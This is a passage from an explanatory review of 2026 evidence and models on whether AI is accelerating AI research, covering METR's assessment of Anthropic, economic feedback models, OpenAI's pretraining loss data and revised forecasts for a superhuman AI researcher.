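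METR has tested how quickly agents run out of such improvements. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which an agent tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Interviews with people who had worked on the same problem suggested that human labor costs about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed. The agent's first improvements were cheap, but its progress leveled off after a few thousand dollars. These results come from a single run, and progress might not level off so early with a better agent or on a different problem.

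*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* independently arrives at a similar threshold and shows why a benchmark chart cannot reveal whether a company has crossed it. Extra chips or staff can also produce rapid progress, and a self-improvement loop that has just crossed the threshold may at first have hardly any visible effect. For example, Epoch AI notes that the faster rise in the best index score since 2024 roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. A new training method could explain that change even if AI systems contributed nothing to the research.

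Companies also learn from one another, so they could cross the threshold together even if none could do so alone. Suppose that each 1% improvement at one of two companies leads to a further 0.6% improvement at that company and 0.5% at its competitor. Each company's successive gains would shrink if it relied only on its own improvements. But if both improve by 1%, each then gains another 1.1%, and the next gains are larger still. Data from one company could therefore understate how close the industry is to self-sustaining acceleration.

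### When growth pays for more chips

Cunningham and colleagues calibrate only the loop that runs on a fixed stock of chips. Davidson and colleagues, in their April 2026 working paper, include a second kind of feedback, in which AI raises economic output and people invest some of that output in more chips and more research. They model the whole economy, so AI progress can also benefit from advances in other sectors.

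In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues model how automation could make economic growth explosive. The result depends on labor's share of national income, how quickly ideas get harder to find in each technology, and the share of tasks that AI performs. They calculate that automating 13% of tasks would be enough if AI did the same share in every sector. Automating 8% would double the economy's steady growth rate. Automating a task in computer hardware research moves the economy about ten times as far toward explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because the difficulty of finding new ideas has risen much more slowly for chips than elsewhere.

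The 13% figure assumes that no human task is a bottleneck. The four economists believe such bottlenecks are important, but they show that automating new tasks fast enough can offset them. Even without bottlenecks, an economy only slightly above the threshold might take many decades to reach an explosion.

Cunningham and colleagues show how to add the economic loops to their condition. With a fourfold uplift, the original loop contributes 0.56, so the others must contribute at least 0.44. Spending on larger training runs could supply this alone if each index point raised the budget for chips by about 7% (0.44/6.5). Even an AI company whose revenue is tripling every year may not meet this threshold, because revenue has many causes and companies finance much of their spending with investors' money. Nobody has a credible estimate of how much a more capable model adds to a company's budget.

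AI's effect on the economy as a whole still looks small. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine out of ten said that AI had not affected their company's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. New chips also need data centers, and local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 US projects in the first three months of 2026. For these reasons, the economic loops are likely to work more slowly than the one inside AI companies.

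### More capable AI or cheaper AI

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, an October 2026 paper by Karthik Tadepalli, does not use the staff poll. It replaces the uncertain link between AI capability and research effort with two quantities that benchmarks can help estimate. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and efficiency is the work it does on those tasks per unit of computing power.

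Progress accelerates only if efficiency and capability both improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, AI does more of the work it can already do, but people still have to do the rest, which slows progress. If only capability improves, a fixed number of chips has to cover a growing list of tasks, so there is less AI labor for each one.

Tadepalli estimates the return on efficiency by dividing the growth rate of efficiency by that of research staff. Efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07, barely above the threshold of one. For capability, Tadepalli starts from METR's time horizon, which has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and attributes 46% of that growth to better software. The lengths of the tasks in METR's tests suggest that each doubling automates about 60% of the research work that previously only people could do. The resulting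 return on capability is 3.45.

| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return on efficiency | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Return on capability | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Both | – | – | 49% |

The simulations draw each input at random from a range of plausible values. Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the ranges only reflect how widely published estimates differ. Efficiency is the lower of the two returns in 80% of the simulations, which is a more robust result. Knowing exactly how fast efficiency grows would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than knowing all the other inputs together.

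The capability estimate is high, but the evidence for it is limited. The 60% figure depends on just 15 tasks, the only ones with measured times that took people more than four hours. Including all tasks longer than one hour lowers the figure to about 30% and the return to roughly 1.4. METR's tests also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much of AI research lacks. To replace the survey, Tadepalli needs a value for how easily one research task can substitute for another. No estimate of this exists, so Tadepalli takes the value from an earlier model of the economy.

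Tadepalli's central estimates pass one test, and Cunningham and colleagues' fail a different one. Tadepalli tests whether progress would eventually keep accelerating if capability and efficiency continued to respond to research as they have in recent years. Cunningham and colleagues test whether the next index point adds enough research effort now. Better AI adds relatively little effort while people still do a large share of the tasks, but it can add more as that share shrinks. A loop that is too weak today could therefore still lead to an explosion later, unless a shortage of experimental compute, which Tadepalli's model leaves out, prevents it.

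### What companies could publish

METR's note names the effect of AI capability on algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link, while Tadepalli gives priority to the growth of efficiency. They disagree partly because Tadepalli's model derives the effect of capability from task lengths and so treats it as better known. AI companies have data on both. Cunningham and colleagues list what they would like companies to release, in addition to the survey of research managers and the interviews with staff.

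| What the data would help estimate | Data that companies could publish |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Computing power used to train models released since 2024, including post-training; efficiency gains for both small and large training runs |
| Growth in research effort | Number of researchers and engineers, by seniority; spending on experiments and on running AI for research, by year; total research spending, with an index of input prices |
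| Response of effort to capability | Trials of how much a more capable model helps; results of AI working alone on real training problems; share of technical advances that AI produced |
| Economic feedback | Spending on data; revenue over time; how better models affect the cost of raising money |

The most obvious gap is spending on running AI for research, for which Cunningham and colleagues found no public figures. Those figures would improve the estimate of how fast research effort is growing. They would also provide a second estimate of the response to capability, as a check on what staff report.

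A company could measure the response to capability in a trial that gives some researchers the latest model and others an older one. Developers who refuse to work without AI might accept this. The models should differ enough in capability to make the effect easy to detect. If they were ten points apart, a response at the 15% threshold would mean about 4.7 times as much research effort with the better one. The trial would also have to cover whole projects, including the wait for experiments.

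Some companies have begun to collect this kind of data. Tadepalli reports that Anthropic divided its model research and development into 378 task categories, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI has automated it. Anthropic published only the totals, so outsiders can't use the ratings in place of the task lengths in Tadepalli's model.

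## The 2026 assessment of Anthropic and the forecasts revised after it

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR's staff saw much of the company data that outside modelers lack. Anthropic had invited them, Chan and Huamani (2026) report in the Associated Press article *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any change was due to AI. On November 5, it reported that they were improving about twice as fast, mostly because of AI. Within a week, forecasters at the AI Futures Project had moved their date for fully automated AI research to 2027.

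### Eleven weeks inside the company

The assessment took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR held about fifteen interviews and studied records of benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes a longer list of evidence from METR, including measurements from each stage of training, Anthropic's own analyses of the speedup from AI, and its forecasts for a future model.

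METR also learned when each unreleased model became available to most employees. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, considers this one of the most useful facts in the assessment, because a model can help with research long before the public hears of it. Dating progress by public releases misses that period. METR did not ask to try the unreleased models itself, so it relied on Anthropic's test scores for them.

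METR alone controlled its methods and conclusions and took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. One team member received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work. Midway through the assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between safety and capabilities.

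### The benchmark measurement

The main published evidence is a version of the Epoch Capabilities Index that Anthropic maintains for its own models, including unreleased ones. METR found that the best score had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it had before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to dprkay (2026), in the LessWrong thread *dprkay's Shortform*, the recent trend on METR's graph is about 29 points a year, which implies that the earlier trend was about 15.

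That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. It omits the uncertainty from choosing which models to include and from assuming how the difficulty of benchmark tasks is distributed. The assumption about difficulty determines how far apart two models are on the scale. Under other reasonable choices the estimate ranges from 1.1, which would leave almost no acceleration to explain, to 2.9. Brinsa reports that most of the alternative assumptions about task difficulty that METR tried fit the data about equally well.

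Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understate how good its models were, which would exaggerate the later rise, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

Forecasts also depend on whether the scores jumped once or have kept rising faster. Mowshowitz notes that, with public models alone, one could argue that the scores jumped with Claude Mythos and otherwise rose at the old rate. The unreleased models make that hard to defend, and adding the latest of them raised the estimated growth rate from about 1.7 to 1.9 times the old one. But dprkay finds that a jump followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate also fits the scores well. A forecaster who assumes that growth continues will predict slower progress than one who uses 1.9, because a jump adds points only once.

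### From a faster rise to its cause

METR's overall conclusion is a judgment based partly on the benchmark result. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. METR guesses that AI accounts for roughly 80% of the current acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace is 1.9 times the old one, AI would account for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before without AI's help.

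| Finding | Figure | What it rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of benchmark scores since October 2025, relative to before | 1.9 times (1.5 to 2.8) | Anthropic's scores and a statistical fit |
| The same, with models from all developers | 1.4 times | Scores and a statistical fit |
| Pace of improvement on well-specified tasks | About 2 times (1.3 to 3 plausible) | METR's judgment, using redacted evidence as well |
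| Share of the current acceleration due to AI | About 80% | METR's guess, using redacted evidence as well |

METR confidently rules out one alternative explanation, that Anthropic's training compute had begun to grow faster. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, gives a related reason to look beyond compute in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writing that most of the recent gains in capability have come from better algorithms and that the company trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations.

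A company could, however, use more computing power for experiments without making its final training runs grow any faster, and Tadepalli attributes much of Anthropic's acceleration to computing power for research and development. One Anthropic researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, while another said that AI had made it worth testing many ideas that people used to skip because each took a day or two to implement. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

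In *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), another LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist offers a different explanation. The faster rise in the best index score from 2024 came mainly from OpenAI, which had introduced reasoning models. Nobody attributed that rise to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's scores showed no such change until late 2025. Perhaps Anthropic simply benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and developers reward success, a year later than OpenAI did.

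This would also help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 when other developers are included, since OpenAI had already sped up by then. OpenAI's scores kept rising at the faster rate, so a speedup that lasts a year is not by itself evidence that AI caused it. METR answers in part that the causes changed over time. It accepts that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, but believes that AI accounted for most of the faster pace by October 2026. Readers cannot properly compare the two accounts because Anthropic redacted METR's reasons.

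### What a reader can do with redacted evidence

Anthropic had the right to remove anything that was not already public. METR could disclose that Anthropic had removed material, and whether a conclusion depended on it. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". The withheld material included estimates of algorithmic progress, intermediate measures of how research was going, and details about bottlenecks and forecasts. These are similar to the quantities that Cunningham and Tadepalli had to estimate from old or indirect data.

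So the public can partly check the benchmark analysis but has to take the rest on trust. METR has earned some of that trust by criticizing Anthropic's earlier risk report and publishing a result about AI coding tools that few people expected. It also acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies if it complains about redactions. According to Brinsa, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but he works for the company under assessment and saw much the same data.

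Full publication would probably not end the argument either. METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were uncertain how to combine it. But publication would let others propose interpretations that METR had not considered, as nostalgebraist and dprkay could with the benchmark scores.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

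In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had estimated that AI was accelerating its research by less than a factor of two. METR also read the private version, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

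The public statement accurately described the company's estimate, which was slightly under two. But nobody can measure the pace of research to within a few percent, and readers were unlikely to guess from "not yet" that the estimate was so close. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative, and concluded that the public report overall understated the acceleration.

The difference matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold at a factor of two. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the threshold is met only if capabilities are improving, or Anthropic expects them to improve, at twice the fastest rate it sustained before AI contributed much to research. The change must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to more computing power or other inputs. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in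 Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's models as of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed this early warning threshold.

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence, thinks the assessment shows that Anthropic has crossed the threshold. Anthropic wrote in its filing to go public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The disagreement may be partly about the baseline. METR compared the latest year with March 2024 to October 2025, which may have included an unusually slow stretch for Anthropic. The policy refers to the fastest sustained rate, and a pace 1.9 times an average rate is less than 1.9 times the fastest one.

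In May, METR had criticized the previous risk report for a related gap. That report concentrated on whether AI could replace researchers entirely, and METR objected that research might speed up substantially long before then. Three months later, Anthropic's public and private reports differed on the question of such a speedup.

### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra works backward from METR's result to estimate how much AI must be helping individual researchers. Each step needs an assumption that METR did not test.

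Greenblatt assumes that algorithms used to provide two thirds of the growth in capabilities and training compute the rest. If total growth doubles and training compute contributes the same as before, algorithms have to provide 5/3 of the old total instead of 2/3, so they have to improve 2.5 times as fast. If they used to provide only half, they have to improve 3 times as fast. Cotra widens the estimate to a range of 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty about the size of the speed-up and AI's share of it.

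The next step is to estimate the labor uplift from the pace of algorithmic progress. If labor and computing power for experiments matter equally, and only labor has sped up, algorithmic progress speeds up by the square root of the labor uplift. The uplift must then be between 4 and 9. Cotra raises this to perhaps 10, because several months of faster progress have used up easy ideas sooner, so keeping up the new pace now takes more work than reaching it did.

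The answer is very sensitive to the inputs. The table repeats the first two steps for other values, with algorithms providing two thirds of ordinary growth. The last column gives labor a weight of one third, in line with Ho and Whitfill's estimate from OpenAI's spending. These calculations go beyond Cotra's own.

| Overall pace, if AI is the only cause | Pace of algorithmic progress | Labor uplift, weight of one half | Labor uplift, weight of one third |
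|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.45 times | 2.1 | 3.0 |
| 1.7 times | 2.05 times | 4.2 | 8.6 |
| 2 times | 2.5 times | 6.3 | 16 |
| 3 times | 4 times | 16 | 64 |

METR's range of plausible speeds, 1.3 to 3, therefore corresponds to anything from a twofold uplift to one that few people would believe.

Cotra notes that an uplift of 10 is surprisingly close to what Anthropic's staff report. Employees who voted with emoji in informal chat polls in October estimated, on average, that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as fast. METR treats this as very loose evidence, and people have overestimated such gains before.

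The poll can also be used to test the formulas that turn productivity into progress. Greenblatt's formula converts a true 12-fold gain into overall progress almost 3 times as fast as without AI. Anthropic's earlier estimate, that doubling the pace would take roughly a fortyfold gain, implies about 1.6 times. METR's figures put AI's effect at about 1.7 times, much closer to the result from Anthropic's estimate. Labor could count for less than Greenblatt assumed. Equally, his formula could be about right and the staff could be overestimating their gain about threefold, or ideas could have become harder to find, as Cotra argues.

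### Whether the acceleration feeds itself

Finally, Cotra says that if the feedback between better AI and faster research keeps compounding, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra calls this extrapolation naive but considers increasing acceleration a reasonable default.

A doubled pace is compatible with both that forecast and one in which progress slows down again. In the basic research formula, suppose that λ and β are both one and that research effort triples every year, so that algorithmic efficiency triples too. AI then doubles research effort overnight and never improves again. At first, algorithms improve twice as fast. But the difficulty of finding new ideas also rises faster, so the pace falls to 1.2 times the old one after a year and 1.06 times after two. Anyone who measured the pace in the first month would find that it had doubled, even though this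 example has no feedback loop.

Anthropic kept adding people and chips throughout the period, so measuring its total progress cannot show whether the acceleration could sustain itself without more of either, even if the pace stayed at twice its old level.

The published trend would not clearly show compounding even if it were happening. METR's main estimate compares the average rates of two periods, but compounding would make the rate rise within the later period. One year of scores leaves the average uncertain between 1.5 and 2.8, which is too imprecise to distinguish a straight line from a gentle curve. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, but it also reports that AI cannot yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training. Researchers described "signs of life" that this could change soon.

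The assessment also bears on a question METR asked in its 2025 pilot, whether effective compute would grow three times as fast for two years before 2029. If index points track effective compute, Anthropic's recent growth is about 1.9 times the earlier rate, though this baseline is later than the pilot's. To reach three times the baseline rate, growth would soon have to speed up by more than half.

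### New dates for a superhuman AI researcher

The AI Futures Project used the same assessment to forecast dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimate that AI now makes overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. Less than three months earlier, even Daniel Kokotajlo, the author who expected the fastest progress, had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speed-up by November 2026. He had put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 at 50%. All the authors now think one is likely to arrive during 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down.

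They count an AI as a "superhuman AI researcher" roughly when a company would rather keep the AI and dismiss all its human researchers than employ the world's best researchers without any AI. They use several methods to estimate when this will happen.

| Method | What it takes for granted | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the recent rise in AI's research taste in a straight line | The pace stays at its new level, and research taste can be inferred from other measures | July or September 2027 |
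| Extend staff reports of uplift exponentially | The reports are accurate | Mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's ratings of how automated its tasks are | The last tasks are no harder to automate than the trend implies | Late 2027 |
| Extend the gain in uplift from each index point | Each further point keeps adding more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| Use a simple model by Tom Davidson | A self-sustaining software acceleration happens | Some time in 2027 |
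| Keep only those runs of the project's own model that reach a 1.7-fold speed-up by November 2026 | The model's structure is right | February 2027 (median) |

The straight-line method shows that much of the revision does not depend on compounding. A milestone 40 index points away takes about 32 months to reach at 15 points a year and about 17 months at 29. A forecaster who accepts METR's measurement therefore has to bring the date forward even without expecting further acceleration. The forecaster also has to judge how many points away the milestone is, and that distance affects the date as much as the rate does.

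The six methods agree on roughly the same year, but they share a lot of evidence, which weakens the support their agreement provides. They rely mainly on METR's estimate or on data from Anthropic, and Davidson's model describes what would follow a self-sustaining acceleration, not whether one is coming. Anthropic also produced the ratings of automated tasks. Mowshowitz quotes the writer Benjamin Todd, who extended those ratings and expects near-full automation to be plausible by the end of 2027, so Todd's forecast is not independent confirmation.

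The last method is somewhat suspect for another reason. Lifland and colleagues run the model many times with different assumptions and discard every run that does not match METR's result. Under Kokotajlo's assumptions, fewer than one run in 25 had reached 1.7 or more. The remaining runs therefore use unusual combinations of assumptions, and the model may be missing something instead. They examined what had gone wrong and reached no strong conclusion.

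They also tried keeping only runs in which AI sped up progress by a factor of 1.2 in May and 1.7 in November. This gave a later date, because AI's effect had grown faster than that in most runs that reached 1.7 in November. A reliable pair of values would be better evidence about compounding than the November figure alone, since it would show how quickly AI's contribution was growing, but nobody outside Anthropic has measured such a pair.

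Other outside forecasters had also expected less. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. Mowshowitz was not surprised by METR's result, because the companies had been saying much the same. In the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, published six weeks before METR's result, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. If METR is right, company insiders judged the speed-up better than independent forecasters did, though METR based its conclusion on the insiders' own records.

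### OpenAI's training data

A second sign of acceleration came in November 2026, when OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 of its models, going back to GPT-3.5 in 2022. Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, so lower is better. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR with Tom Cunningham, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. Standard scaling laws would suggest that the decline should slow.

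The figures of seven and two are not comparable, because pretraining loss leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

The loss of OpenAI's models shows a break in trend, but their scores on capability indexes show no matching break. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) describes a note in which METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how well they use longer answers. METR reviews such notes less thoroughly than its reports.

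Another explanation for the drop in loss hardly involves AI. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition together. On this account, ordinary human work had accumulated, and OpenAI got the benefit all at once when it solved its problems with large training runs. Two years of progress at the old average rate lowers loss by 0.044, which takes about three and a half months at the new rate. But the old average includes the period when pretraining had stalled, so the backlog could be considerably larger.

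Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, expects AI to help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027, which suggests he does not think the 2026 drop in loss was that burst. If gw is right, the loss should fall more slowly again once the backlog is gone. Continued steep progress would strengthen the case that AI caused the drop. Outsiders will be able to see which happens only if OpenAI or its competitors keep publishing the figures.

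Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes Pachocki's view that releasing the data gives competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures outweighs this. Kaplan responded in December with Anthropic's own loss curve, a month after Anthropic had redacted much of METR's evidence for fear of helping competitors.

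### Faster at what can be checked

Everything METR measured at Anthropic concerns tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan consider this a serious limit. Their paper *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published five days after METR's assessment, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and open-ended ones. They expect AI to be transformative and to keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research. But they do not assume that this ends in superintelligence, and they think changes in people and organizations will determine how fast AI affects the world.

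METR shares part of the concern and lists the focus on well-specified tasks among the reasons it could be overstating the acceleration. An agent that gets better at reducing a test error may get no better at deciding which error is worth reducing. If that decision holds back research, the next doubling will be harder than the first.

But AI research may be less exposed to this problem than most work, because it is easy to check whether a model trains faster or predicts text better. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, which predates the assessment, draws a similar divide between kinds of task and predicts by far the strongest gains in software work that is easy to check and needs few new ideas. Yet it raises the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to slightly under 30%. Someone can therefore agree with Kapoor,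 Bommasani and Narayanan about the chasm and still expect research to be automated sooner than they did before.

The economist Ege Erdil expects full automation more than a decade later than the AI Futures Project does. In a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on November 27, 2026, three weeks after METR's assessment, Erdil gave a median date of 2040. He also gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, which is a high probability for an event of that size within about two years.

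The two forecasts differ enough to be tested soon. Lifland and colleagues give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks arrives before 2028, assuming no major deliberate slowdown. Erdil gives a 20% chance that a similar event happens before 2029. If it happens before 2028, the weight given to a forecaster at 50% should rise by a factor of at least 2.5 relative to Erdil's. If 2027 ends without it and without such a slowdown, Erdil's weight should rise by a factor of at least 1.6 relative to that forecaster's.
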